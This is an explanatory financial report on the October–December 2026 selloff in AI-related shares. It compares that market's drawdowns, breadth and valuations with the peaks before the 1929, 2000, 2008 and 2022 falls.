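# The October 2026 AI Selloff Compared with the Market Peaks of 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022

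## What happened to AI shares in October 2026, and which earlier crashes were they compared with?

The October 2026 AI selloff was a fall in the shares of companies that build, house or supply artificial intelligence, and later in the wider US stock market. It followed a record close on 6 October 2026 for the S&P 500, the index investors most often use to measure US shares. The index was 3.1% below that record at the end of October, 11.6% below it on 20 November and 5.3% below it on 2 December. Analysts compared the market with those that preceded the crashes of 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022, citing borrowing, interest rates, high share prices relative to profits and the number of shares that had already fallen.

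"AI shares" is a loose label for the shares of chip companies such as Nvidia, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) and Intel, the large technology firms that buy chips (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet), and firms such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power. Their prices tend to move together because Alphabet's capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers) is revenue for the companies that make the equipment. If investors doubt that a data center will pay for itself, they have reason to sell shares in both the firm building it and its chip suppliers.

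All the comparisons use a few market terms. A share index combines the prices of many shares into one number. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies and is capitalization-weighted, meaning each company counts in proportion to its market value. A drawdown is the percentage by which a share or an index has fallen from its previous peak. Investors call a drawdown of at least 10% a correction and one of at least 20% a bear market. The price-earnings ratio is a share's price divided by a year's earnings per share, so at a ratio of 25, a buyer pays $25 for each dollar of annual profit. A bond yield is the yearly return from buying a bond at its current price and holding it until it is repaid, so yields rise when bond prices fall.

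### From the chip peak to the record close

Chip shares peaked first. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks US-traded chip companies, reached its record on 22 June, according to *The AI sell-off compared to well-known stock market crashes* (2026), a set of charts from the data company Kadoa. The S&P 500 kept rising for another fifteen weeks.

On 6 October the S&P 500 closed at 7,818.93, according to *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), a market report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Nasdaq Composite, a broad index weighted heavily toward technology companies, also set a record, at 27,599.79. Ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose that day. Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion, and AMD reached a new high, although the chip index was still below its June level.

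Some investors were already uneasy. In a note quoted by Xinhua, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, who runs the equities business of the bank UBS, warned that the rally's breadth had narrowed, meaning that fewer stocks were sharing in the rise. Hoffmann-Burchardi still strongly believed in AI's growth and advised clients to diversify. *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026), published by the news site Semafor the next morning, also reported that gains for AI firms had outweighed declines among financial, healthcare and consumer companies. The yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond was about 5.3%, close to its highest since 2002.

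### The October earnings reports

The S&P 500 fell on five of the next six trading days. The sharpest fall was 1.1% on 14 October, its worst day since July. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report, linked the drop to faster inflation in September, which raised expectations that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would increase interest rates. More expensive borrowing could slow the building of data centers, and AI stocks contributed most to the index's fall. On 16 October, the S&P 500 lost another 1.1% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.1%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026).

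Then the large technology companies began reporting their results for July to September. Meta's revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, more than analysts expected, but its shares fell about 7% on 22 October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) linked the day's losses to Meta's spending plans and worries about how the industry would finance its construction. CoreWeave and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, each dropped more than 10%. The PHLX Semiconductor index fell nearly 6%. Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, lost almost 12% after a warning that supply constraints would delay its shipments.

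Yet the S&P 500 lost only 1.2% that day, and six of its eleven sectors rose. Paul Nolte, a market strategist at the advisory firm Murphy & Sylvest, called it "a wonderful day on Wall Street" for everything except technology. Nolte described technology as the market's golden child "up until about June".

Alphabet's results produced the same split on a larger scale. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reported that the company's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day in more than twenty years of trading. Four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, but the index slipped 0.3% because Alphabet makes up so much of it.

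Alphabet's revenue rose 25% from a year earlier to $127.58 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026), but analysts had expected more. A share's price already reflects what investors expect, so even fast growth can disappoint them. Net income fell to $26.17 billion. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after purchases of property and equipment, was minus $9.07 billion. Those purchases had topped $51 billion in a single quarter. A company can cover such a deficit for a time with savings or borrowing, but the figure gave investors a concrete reason to ask when the data centers would earn back their cost.

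Other companies' shares moved for less obvious reasons. Shares in the software firm ServiceNow fell about 27% on 29 October. Microsoft's shares fell slightly even though revenue at Azure, its cloud-computing business, had grown 48%.

Amazon and Intel published their own figures after the close that day. 凤凰网's *美股两大科技巨头，盘后跳水* (2026), a report on the website of the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix, put Amazon's revenue at $201.9 billion, up 12%, and its net profit at $20.7 billion, down about 2%. Amazon kept its forecast of roughly $220 billion in capital spending for 2026. The report also gave free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion for the quarter, but this is more likely a twelve-month figure, since Amazon attributed it to a $94.8 billion rise in equipment purchases over the previous twelve months. It is therefore probably not comparable with Alphabet's quarterly deficit.

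Amazon's shares fell as much as 12% in after-hours trading but ended the next day only 1.4% lower. Intel's shares did not recover and closed 28.6% down on 30 October, the stock's worst day in 52 years according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026).

Part of Intel's fall, the largest single fall of the month, probably had to do with ordinary computers rather than demand for AI. Intel had beaten analysts' earnings estimates, and its data-center revenue had jumped nearly 80% to $7.3 billion. But it forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion, below the $17 billion analysts had expected on average. Sales in the division that includes its personal-computer chips had fallen 5%, and 凤凰网 reported that Intel's chief financial officer expected the slowdown in the personal-computer market to last at least into the first half of 2027.

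The S&P 500 ended October at 7,580.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). That was a drawdown of 3.1%, far short of a correction. Technology shares did worse. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 6.7% over the month, and its members lost about $2 trillion in market value, according to a Reuters figure cited in trend.at's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026). The US market as a whole had not crashed, so anyone who invoked 1929 or 2000 in October was comparing 2026 with the months around a peak.

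### November and early December

The fall spread beyond technology on 5 November. The S&P 500 dropped 4.4% to 7,353.73 and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5%, with losses in all eleven sectors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). The Cboe Volatility Index, which measures how much movement option traders expect in the S&P 500, jumped 70% in a day. Jay Hatfield, chief executive of the fund manager Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called the selloff "a true panic" over chip stocks.

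Xinhua attributed the losses to fear that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would bring tighter limits on data-center construction. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because the index closed at about 7,689 on 4 November, the day after the vote, which was higher than at the end of October. Investors may have needed a day to react to the results, or something else may have caused the selling. Like most explanations of a single day's market move, Xinhua's rests on what traders told reporters that afternoon.

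By 6 November, chip stocks were 36% below their June record, according to Kadoa, while the S&P 500 was down 5.7%. The S&P 500 then gained 2.5% in the week to 13 November, its best week since August, according to Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). But it was already slipping again by the end of that week and went on to fall for seven sessions in a row, its longest losing streak since the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020.

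On 20 November, the last of those days, the S&P 500 fell 3.7% to 6,910.39. That put it in a correction, 11.6% below its record close and about 12% below its intraday high. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3% and finished 18% below its 6 October close. These levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The Nasdaq-100 briefly passed the 20% decline that defines a bear market, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), which cited the news agency UPI.

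Nvidia fell 14% that Friday after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, was examining its accounting practices. Nvidia had lost more than 40% since 6 October. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public that week, and they fell about 9% on their second day of trading.

By then, reporters were giving more reasons for the selloff. Rennison (2026), in the *New York Times* article *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*, traced the worry to doubts that future profits would justify spending that AI companies had financed with debt. The article also cited possible new hurdles for data centers after the elections, signs of supply shortages in company reports, and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. Large profits at Nvidia and strong initial demand for Anthropic's shares had not reassured investors.

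AI shares then partly recovered. On 25 November the market made up most of a steep early loss, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). On 1 December AMD rose 8.4%, Nvidia rose 2.7%, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,404.20, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

The S&P 500 was almost unchanged on 2 December, at 7,401.26, as investors moved money from technology into health care, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The index had by then recovered a little over half of its losses between 6 October and 20 November. On 4 December it fell 1.5% and its technology sector fell 3.8%, with Nvidia again leading the decline, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

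### The four earlier markets

People don't always remember crashes by the year in which prices peaked. The market that crashed in 2008 had peaked in October 2007, and the one that fell in 2022 had peaked on January 3 of that year. A study of conditions before the fall should therefore compare October 2026 with 2007 and late 2021.

**1929.** US shares rose through most of the 1920s, led by companies in new industries such as radio, cars and electric power, and many buyers paid partly with borrowed money. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, rose roughly sixfold between 1921 and its peak on 3 September 1929. Historians have never agreed on a single trigger for the crash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had raised its lending rate in August, and prices had been falling for weeks when the Dow lost 23% in two days, on 28 and 29 October. The Dow did not reach its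 low until the summer of 1932, during the Great Depression and after waves of bank failures.

**2000.** Internet, telecommunications and computer shares soared in the second half of the 1990s, and the Nasdaq Composite rose more than sixfold in just over five years. It peaked on 10 March 2000, and the S&P 500 peaked two weeks later. Here too, the decline followed several pressures rather than a single shock. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since the previous summer, young internet companies were running out of cash, and telecommunications firms had built far more capacity than customers would pay for. Prices fell until October 2002, with several rallies along the way.

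**2008.** The boom before this crash was in houses and credit more than in shares. American house prices had climbed for years on easy mortgage lending and began to fall in 2006. Banks and investors around the world held securities whose value depended on those mortgages. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 9 October 2007, as losses on these securities were starting to surface. It had already lost about a fifth of its value when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008, the event most people associate with the crash. The index reached its low in March 2009.

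Before the 2022 decline, share prices had risen steeply during the pandemic, especially in technology, while interest rates were close to zero. The S&P 500 peaked on 3 January 2022. As inflation climbed to its highest rate in forty years, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March to more than 4% by December. Higher rates make future profits worth less today, so the companies whose profits are furthest in the future are hurt most. The index reached its low in October. No major US bank failed that year, and the economy avoided a deep recession.

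### How far they fell and how long they took

The table gives Kadoa's figures for the four earlier falls and a 2026 decline calculated from the closing levels in Xinhua's reports.

| Usual name | S&P 500 record close | Largest drawdown | Time to regain the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | September 1929 | 86% | 25 years |
| 2000 | March 2000 | 49% | 7.2 years |
| 2008 | October 2007 | 57% | 5.5 years |
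| 2022 | January 2022 | 25% | 2.0 years |
| 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 11.6% at 20 November; 5.3% at 2 December | Not regained by 2 December |

These figures cover prices only and leave out dividends, the payments companies make to shareholders. With dividends reinvested, most of the recoveries were shorter. The figures also describe the worst case, someone who invested all their money on the day of the record high and added nothing later. For the years before 1957, the series uses the S&P 500's predecessor, an index of 90 stocks.

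Recovery times grow faster than drawdowns partly because an index that falls by a fraction *d* must then rise by *d*/(1 − *d*) to get back to where it started. It needs a gain of 33% after a 25% fall, and 96% after a 49% fall. After the 86% fall that followed the 1929 peak, prices had to multiply by about seven. The S&P 500 needed a gain of 13% from its close on 20 November 2026 to recover.

How severe a selloff looks also depends heavily on the index. After 2000 the Nasdaq Composite fell 78% and took 15.1 years to regain its record; chip stocks fell 87% and took 17.7 years. In the 2026 selloff, chip stocks had already fallen severely by 6 November, when the S&P 500 had lost less than 6%. But chip stocks are volatile. They had fallen 35% in 2020, 47% in 2022 and 40% in April 2025, and each time they regained their record within about two years.

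The S&P 500 has also fallen sharply outside 1929, 2000, 2008 and 2022. It lost 34% in 1987 and regained its peak in 1.9 years. It lost 34% again in the pandemic crash of 2020 and recovered in six months. In April 2025 it had a 19% drawdown, deeper than any in the 2026 selloff up to 20 November, and recovered within four months.

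## What did it mean that 84% of S&P 500 stocks were 10% below their highs?

In mid-October 2026 the S&P 500 was within about 2% of its record, yet about 84% of its members were at least 10% below their own highs. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Nears Record as 84% of Members Remain Below Their Peaks* (2026) published this figure on 18 October and also reported that about 59% of members were at least 20% below their peaks, 41% were more than 30% below, and 17% had lost more than half their value. By the usual definition of a 20% fall, most companies in the index were in a bear market, although the index itself had not had a correction.

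These groups overlap, because a stock that has halved has also fallen by 10%. If each stock is counted only once, 16% were less than 10% below their peaks, 25% were between 10% and 20% below, 18% were between 20% and 30% below, 24% were between 30% and 50% below, and 17% were more than 50% below. The median stock had fallen between 20% and 30%.

### All-time highs or one-year highs?

EconoTimes, a financial news site, did not say who had calculated the figures. It also did not say whether a company's "individual peak" was its all-time high or its 52-week high. The difference can be large. For example, if a share reached $100 in 2021 but has traded between $40 and $52 for the past year, then at $50 it is 50% below its all-time high but only 4% below its 52-week high.

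Counts based on 52-week highs were much lower than 59%. MarketWatch found 191 members, or about 38% of the index, at least 20% below their 52-week highs, according to International Business Times' *The S&P 500 Is Up More Than 10% This Year* (2026). Tiarsmith (2026) collected several other counts in *Three Weeks Before The Midterms, Donald Trump Has A Stock Market Problem*, including some that covered far more companies than the S&P 500.

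| Shares counted | Date (October 2026) | High used | Share about 20% or more below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Published 18 October | Not stated, probably all-time | 59% |
| S&P 500 | Early October | 52-week | 44% |
| S&P 500 | 9 October | 52-week | 34.8% |
| S&P 500 | Published 16 October | 52-week | 38% |
| Russell 3000, nearly the whole US market | 5 October | June 2026 | 51% |
| US shares that one data site called "eligible" | 12 October | Not stated | 56% |

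A later article gives another reason to think that the 59% refers to all-time highs. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Sits Near Record With About 60% of Members in Bear-Market* (2026) put the median stock about 15% below its peak on 21 October. The figures from 18 October imply that the median stock had fallen more than 20%. The market moved little between those dates, so the two articles almost certainly used different peaks.

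If the 84% and the 59% are measured from all-time highs, they include companies whose troubles had nothing to do with the autumn of 2026. *A Bloodbath in the Stock Market?* (Carlson, 2026) listed Nike at 79% below its all-time high, Chipotle at 55% and Pepsi at 32%. A count based on all-time highs includes Nike, whose shares peaked in 2021, in the same way as a chip company that peaked in June 2026.

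Measuring from the peak also leaves out the gain that came before it. On 1 November, Meta was 20% below its high, but it had risen about 40% in a single month on the way to that high. Someone who bought at the start of that month would have been about 12% ahead, because 1.40 × 0.80 = 1.12.

Carlson, who manages portfolios at Ritholtz Wealth Management, also looked at returns since the start of the year, which were much better. At the end of October, two-thirds of S&P 500 members were up for 2026, and nearly half were up by 10% or more. The median gain was around 9%, and a few very large winners pulled the average up to almost 15%. EconoTimes still put about 60% of members in a bear market on 3 November, so at least a quarter of the index must have been both in a bear market and up for the year.

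### How an index can rise while most of its members fall

The S&P 500 weights companies by market value. Nvidia was worth nearly $6 trillion in early October, so a 1% rise in its stock moved the index about a hundred times as much as a 1% rise in the stock of a company worth $60 billion. In an equal-weighted index, the two rises would have the same effect.

Suppose that ten companies make up 40% of an index of 500. Their shares rise 10% and the other 490 fall 5%. The capitalization-weighted index changes by

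0.40 × 10% − 0.60 × 5% = +1%

and the equal-weighted index by

(10 × 10% − 490 × 5%) ÷ 500 = −4.7%.

The headline index has gone up on a day when 98% of its members went down.

Timing widens the gap. An index peaks on the day its members' combined value is highest, and few members are likely to reach their own peaks that day. For example, an index might have two companies, one worth $100 billion in June and the other $80 billion, that swap values by October. The index is at its record of $180 billion on both dates, but in October the first company is in a bear market, 20% below its high.

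If an index's membership stays the same, its average stock (weighted by each stock's value at its own peak) must be at least as far below its high as the index is below its own. Almost any market therefore has some gap like the one in October. To judge whether 84% was unusual, we would need the typical figure for days when the index is 2% below its record, which EconoTimes did not give.

The timing of each stock's peak mattered. The largest technology companies peaked on different days, and by late October most of them were well below their highs too. In a 25 October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Far Each Major Asset Has Fallen From Its All-Time High* (2026), the market commentator Charlie Bilello listed the S&P 500 as 3% below its all-time high, Apple 1%, Microsoft 5%, Nvidia 13%, Amazon 14%, Meta 19%, Alphabet 22% and Tesla 26%. Of these companies, only Apple was closer to its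 peak than the index was.

Still, most of the gains that carried the index to its record came from a few companies. Ten stocks supplied about 70% of the S&P 500's advance after 30 March, according to EconoTimes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that 42 stocks tied to AI had produced 60% to 80% of the index's price return since January 2024. The same 42 companies accounted for 60% to 80% of the growth in earnings, so profit growth was concentrated too.

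EconoTimes reported that Michael Cembalest, who chairs investment strategy at the bank's asset and wealth management arm, found that only about 30% of S&P 500 stocks had beaten the index over three years. Because a stock can rise by several hundred percent but can't fall by more than 100%, a few big winners tend to lift an index above its typical member, so the figure isn't as bad as it sounds.

Tiarsmith reported, citing the trading firm Citadel Securities, that Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Meta had together added about 300 points to the index, while the other 496 members had subtracted about 150. Tiarsmith wrote that this happened "over three quarters", but the index rose by more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026, which is far more than a net gain of 150 points. The figures may cover only the third quarter.

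### Breadth in the days before the record

The market showed clear signs of weak breadth before the S&P 500 reached its record on 6 October. Four days earlier, MarketWatch's *The stock market is anything but normal right now* (2026) reported that technology had been the only one of the eleven sectors to rise in September. It also reported that indexes of small and medium-sized companies had fallen sharply, partly because rising bond yields hurt firms that depend on borrowing.

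Investors often compare a share's price with its moving average, which is its average closing price over a set number of past trading days. A price below the 50-day average suggests the share has been falling lately, and a price below the 200-day average suggests a longer decline. Roughly 80% of S&P 500 stocks were below their 50-day averages, the most since the selloff of March 2026, which followed the start of the Iran war. About 60% were below their 200-day averages, the most since the tariff crisis of April 2025.

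On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), more stocks had also been at 52-week lows than at 52-week highs for 23 sessions in a row, the longest run since October 2023.

The Invesco S&P 500 Equal Weight ETF, which holds every stock in the index in equal proportion, was on course for its seventh consecutive weekly loss. That would tie its longest losing streak since May 2022, and an eighth loss would make the streak its longest since at least 2003. The equal-weighted index was about 6% below its record, which Tiarsmith dated to 14 August, seven weeks before the MarketWatch article.

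On MarketWatch's earlier dates (May 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and March 2026), the S&P 500 had itself fallen well below its record, so it was no surprise that most of its stocks had too. October 2026 was odd because such readings appeared when the index was almost at a new high.

Scott Brown, founder of the research firm Brown Technical Insights, told MarketWatch that technology was "hanging in there" while everything else fell. This was true of the technology sector as a whole, and of Meta and Microsoft, but many of the weak stocks were chip companies that supplied the AI boom. In mid-October, 96% of semiconductor stocks were more than 20% below their June highs, compared with about 4% of banks, according to Capital Blueprint figures cited by Tiarsmith.

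### Does weak breadth predict a fall?

MarketWatch reported two views of what would come next. If the bond market calmed, investors might move money back into the laggards, and small companies would lead a strong rally. Alternatively, the AI companies holding up the index might start to fall too. Jonathan Krinsky, a strategist at the brokerage BTIG who studies price patterns, expected the gap between the S&P 500 and its equal-weighted version to narrow in either case, and thought this was more likely to happen through a fall in the S&P 500.

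Pessimists can point to precedents. Analysts often use the NYSE advance-decline line, a running total of the stocks that rise each day minus those that fall. It peaked about two months before the S&P 500's record high in January 2022 and about four months before the one in October 2007. Before the dot-com crash, it peaked in April 1998, almost two years before the S&P 500 did in March 2000. An investor who sold in April 1998 would have missed a further gain of more than a third in the index.

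But breadth has also been weak when no crash followed. In the first five months of 2023, the S&P 500 gained about 9% while the equal-weighted index was roughly flat. The S&P 500 lost about 10% between July and October that year but set a new record the following January. In the second quarter of 2024, the S&P 500 rose about 4% while the equal-weighted index fell almost 3%. The lagging stocks then caught up, and the S&P 500 ended the year higher.

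Narrow markets have preceded crashes, ordinary corrections and further gains, and the wait has ranged from two months to two years. A list drawn only from the months before crashes would leave out the narrow markets that weren't followed by one.

TheTradingTools, a market-data site, has a "Hidden Bear" signal that turns on when the capitalization-weighted index is less than 10% below its recent high and the equal-weighted index is at least two percentage points further below its own. By 12 October the signal had been on for 18 sessions. According to Tiarsmith, days with the signal had preceded gains 93% of the time, which would make it a poor warning of disaster and, if anything, a reason to buy.

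That 93% deserves caution, though. Tiarsmith did not say how long after the signal the gains were measured, or which years the count covered. Share prices rise over most long periods anyway, so the figure needs to be compared with the rate for ordinary days. The signal also comes in runs. Its 18 sessions in September and October would count as 18 cases, although they belong to one episode and would mostly succeed or fail together. A few long runs during rising markets could therefore produce a very high success rate.

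Old records of breadth may not apply to a market this concentrated. Eric Balchunas, who analyses funds at Bloomberg Intelligence, noted on 2 October that the S&P 500 was close to a record with 75% of its stocks below their 50-day averages. He called such record highs "historically rare but increasingly normal", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 nears an all-time high with 75% of its stocks below* (2026), and suggested that the cause was the size of the top ten companies, which have bought up so many others.

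The arithmetic supports Balchunas. If the ten largest companies make up 20% of an index and all the others fall 5%, the ten must gain 20% to keep the index level. If they make up 40%, they need to gain only 7.5%. The same weakness among the other stocks can therefore coincide with a record high far more easily than it once could. A reading that was exceptional in a less concentrated market may now be fairly common, and it is less useful for predicting what comes next.

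### Was it the first time in history?

On 23 October the Kobeissi Letter, a market newsletter, posted a bolder version of the claim on X. It said the S&P 500 had never before been 3% from a record with nearly 60% of its members in a bear market. The post, reproduced in *For the first time in history, nearly 60% of the S&P 500’s* (Mark, 2026), offered no historical data to support this.

The claim could be true, but checking it would require the list of S&P 500 members for every past date, since today's list leaves out companies that were dropped after their shares collapsed. It would also require choosing between all-time and 52-week highs. Measured from 52-week highs, about 38% of members were in a bear market a week before the post, so the "nearly 60%" figure depends on measuring from older peaks, such as Nike's. March 2000 is the obvious date to check, because the S&P 500 set a record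 that month after the shares of many companies outside technology had been falling for a year or more.

Even if this was a first, it might not mean much. The post combined two thresholds, 60% of members and 3% from a record, that happened to describe the market that week. An analyst with enough freedom to choose such thresholds can find something unprecedented in almost any month.

The newsletter called the situation behind its figure "a historic opportunity". Others used similar figures to warn of a "stealth bear market", a term that Tiarsmith noted has no formal definition. Anyone who bought the whole index because of the post lost money at first, as the index fell from about 3% below its record to 11.6% below by 20 November.

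### The rotation into other stocks

The gap that MarketWatch described on 2 October began to close almost at once. Over the four weeks to 30 October, the equal-weighted S&P 500 rose 4.4% while the standard index fell 1.1%, according to figures from the trading firm IG that EconoTimes reported. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier example. If ten companies that make up 40% of the standard index fall 10% and the other 490 rise 5%, the standard index loses 1% and the equal-weighted one gains 4.7%.

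Investors call such a shift of money from one group of shares to another a rotation. It did not happen every day; on 19 October the S&P 500 rose 0.4% even though most US stocks outside AI and technology fell. But over the month the laggards recovered and many of the leaders declined, so both outcomes that MarketWatch had presented as alternatives were happening at once.

On 5 November semiconductor stocks fell more than 11%, and South Korea's market, home to two of the largest makers of memory chips, fell almost 14%. Total losses still varied widely between sectors, as Carlson (2026) showed the next day in *Diversification & Drawdowns*. Technology was close to a bear market, and industrial, communication and energy companies had fallen more than 10% from their recent highs. Materials, real estate, financials, health care and consumer staples were all down less than 3%.

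These figures complicate the idea that the weak stocks of September were an early warning. Financial, health-care and consumer companies were among those whose declines had worried investors in early October, but a month later financials, health care and consumer staples were among the safest sectors. An investor who sold the weak shares and kept the strong ones would have lost more in the selloff. The widespread declines did show that the index depended on a small group of companies, which became a serious problem once investors had reasons to doubt that group.

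By mid-November, the S&P 500 often fell while many of its stocks rose. On the morning of 13 November, the index was down 1% even though more of its stocks were rising than falling. The research firm Bespoke joked that "of course" breadth was positive, and said it was now surprising to see most stocks rise on a strong day for the index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Down 1% With Positive Breadth* (2026).

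Meanwhile the leaders kept falling. On 17 November a headline in the newsletter Daily Chartbook's *More than half of Nasdaq 100 members are in a bear market* (2026) gave a similar measure for the index most closely tied to technology. On the morning of 25 November the Nasdaq-100 was 19.5% below its peak, according to a post by the research firm Hedgeye in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026). The S&P 500 had entered a correction five days earlier, the outcome Krinsky had considered more likely.

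## How expensive were shares compared with 1929, 2000, 2007 and 2021?

In October 2026, US shares cost more relative to companies' past profits than at the peaks of 1929, 2007 and January 2022, but slightly less than in March 2000. Relative to the profits analysts expected over the coming year, they were probably cheaper than in 2000. Much of the argument about an AI bubble is about which of these measures to trust.

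### Two price-earnings ratios

The ordinary price-earnings ratio can mislead because it uses a single year's earnings, and profits swing with the economy. In March 2009 the S&P 500 traded at more than 100 times its members' reported earnings for the past year, even though its price was the lowest in twelve years. Bank losses had wiped out most of the profits.

The economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller popularized a ratio that smooths out these swings, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE):

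CAPE = price ÷ average yearly earnings per share over the past ten years, with everything adjusted for inflation

However, CAPE lags when profits jump. Suppose an index earns $100 a year for nine years and then $200 in the tenth. The ten-year average is $110, so at a price of $4,000 the CAPE is 36, although buyers are paying only 20 times the latest year's earnings. CAPE makes the index look far too expensive if the jump is permanent, while the ratio of 20 makes it look too cheap if the jump is temporary.

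The forward price-earnings ratio looks ahead instead:

forward ratio = price ÷ earnings per share that analysts forecast for the next 12 months

The forward ratio reflects new profits immediately, but the forecasts can be badly wrong. At the October 2007 peak, the ratio was a modest 15, based on forecast earnings of about $104 per unit of the index. In 2008 the companies earned about $50 per unit, even before counting many one-off losses, so buyers at the peak had paid more than 30 times the next year's earnings.

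| Market peak | CAPE | Forward ratio |
|---|---|---|
| September 1929 | 32.6 | None |
| March 2000 | 43.2 | 25.2 |
| October 2007 | 27.3 | 15.1 |
| January 2022 | 36.9 | 21.4 |
| October 2026 | About 40 (estimate) | 22 a year earlier |

The CAPE figures for the four earlier peaks come from Shiller's data, which use monthly average prices. CAPE peaked slightly before the market did, at 44.2 in December 1999 and 38.6 in November 2021. The forward ratios for 2000, 2007 and 2022 come from J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Guide to the Markets*. There is no forward ratio for 1929 because nobody collected analysts' forecasts systematically then.

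*AI's bubble watch*, an explainer from the investment research firm Edison Group, gave a CAPE of 39.56, apparently in autumn 2025. The estimate for October 2026 updates that figure. The S&P 500 rose about 14% over the year, while the ten-year average of earnings lost a weak year, 2015–16, and gained a very strong one. That change and inflation probably raised the average by 10% to 15%, which puts CAPE between 39 and 41. By the same method, CAPE was still about 36 at the low of 20 November, above its level in September 1929.

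The forward ratio of 22 comes from *IMF Warns US Stocks Are Overpriced and Overdue for Sharp Correction*, an autumn 2025 Investing.com article about an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report. Prices rose 14% over the following year, so the ratio would have fallen only if analysts raised their forecasts by more than 14%. A 25% rise in forecasts, for example, would have lowered it to 20.

A higher ratio at the peak did not reliably mean a deeper fall. Of the four peaks, shares were cheapest in October 2007 on both measures, yet the S&P 500 then fell further than it did after 2000. CAPE was higher in January 2022 than in 1929, but the market then fell far less. The ratios do not show how far profits are about to drop, which mattered most in 2008.

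### Nvidia and Cisco

The largest technology companies of March 2000 were much more expensive than their counterparts in the AI boom. Goldman Sachs strategists calculated in October 2025 that Cisco, which made internet equipment, had traded at about 100 times the earnings analysts expected roughly two years ahead. Oracle had traded at about 85 times, Microsoft at 53 and Intel at 42. The seven largest together had traded at 52 times. The strategists put the median for the seven technology giants of 2025, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, at about 27.

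Nvidia earned about $43 billion in the quarter to January 2026, or $172 billion a year at that rate. Its market value of nearly $6 trillion at the October record was about 35 times that annual profit. Its profits had grown further by October, so the ratio to current earnings was lower.

AI shares were still expensive compared with the rest of the market. The Bank of England's *All chips in!*, a study of how a fall in AI shares would affect the financial system, gave them a median forward price-earnings ratio of 31 in early October 2025, against 19 for the S&P 500. The 19 is lower than the IMF's 22, probably because a median gives the most valuable companies no extra weight. AI companies' earnings would have to grow by 63% to bring their ratio down to 19 at unchanged prices. That would take three and a half years at 15% annual growth, or a little over two years at 25%.

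Cisco's shares traded at 100 times earnings in 2000, so its profit had to grow much more than Nvidia's would to justify the price. Cisco's yearly profit nearly quadrupled over the next 25 years, but its shares regained their March 2000 high only in December 2025. Nvidia's lower ratio gives its shareholders more room for disappointment, provided its current profits last. But chip makers' profits have often been cyclical, and a low ratio based on unusually high earnings can be as misleading as the market's ratio was in 2007.

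### Did shares offer more than bonds?

Whether a CAPE of 40 is too high depends partly on what else an investor could buy. Dividing 1 by the ratio gives the earnings yield, the profit behind each dollar of share price, which is 2.5% at a CAPE of 40. Since CAPE's earnings are adjusted for inflation, the natural comparison is with inflation-protected government bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. If those bonds also yield 2.5%, shares offer no extra yield for their greater risk.

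| Peak | Earnings yield from CAPE | Real ten-year bond yield | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1929 | 3.1% | About 3.6% | −0.5 |
| March 2000 | 2.3% | About 4.2% | −1.9 |
| October 2007 | 3.7% | 2.2% | +1.5 |
| January 2022 | 2.7% | −0.7% | +3.4 |
| October 2026 | About 2.5% | About 2.9% | −0.4 |

The US government first sold inflation-protected bonds in 1997, so the 1929 figure is the yield on ordinary long-term government bonds. This is a fair substitute because consumer prices had barely changed for several years. The October 2026 figure is the yield at the start of the year, about 1.9%, plus one percentage point. In *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune interview, the investor Owen Lamont said that long-term real interest rates had risen by about that much during 2026.

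By this measure, October 2026 resembled 1929 more than 2022. Shares were also expensive in January 2022, but inflation-protected bonds were so expensive that their buyers accepted a yield below zero. Shares offered 3.4 percentage points more than those bonds. That margin didn't protect shareholders, because it depended on bond yields staying low, and yields soon rose.

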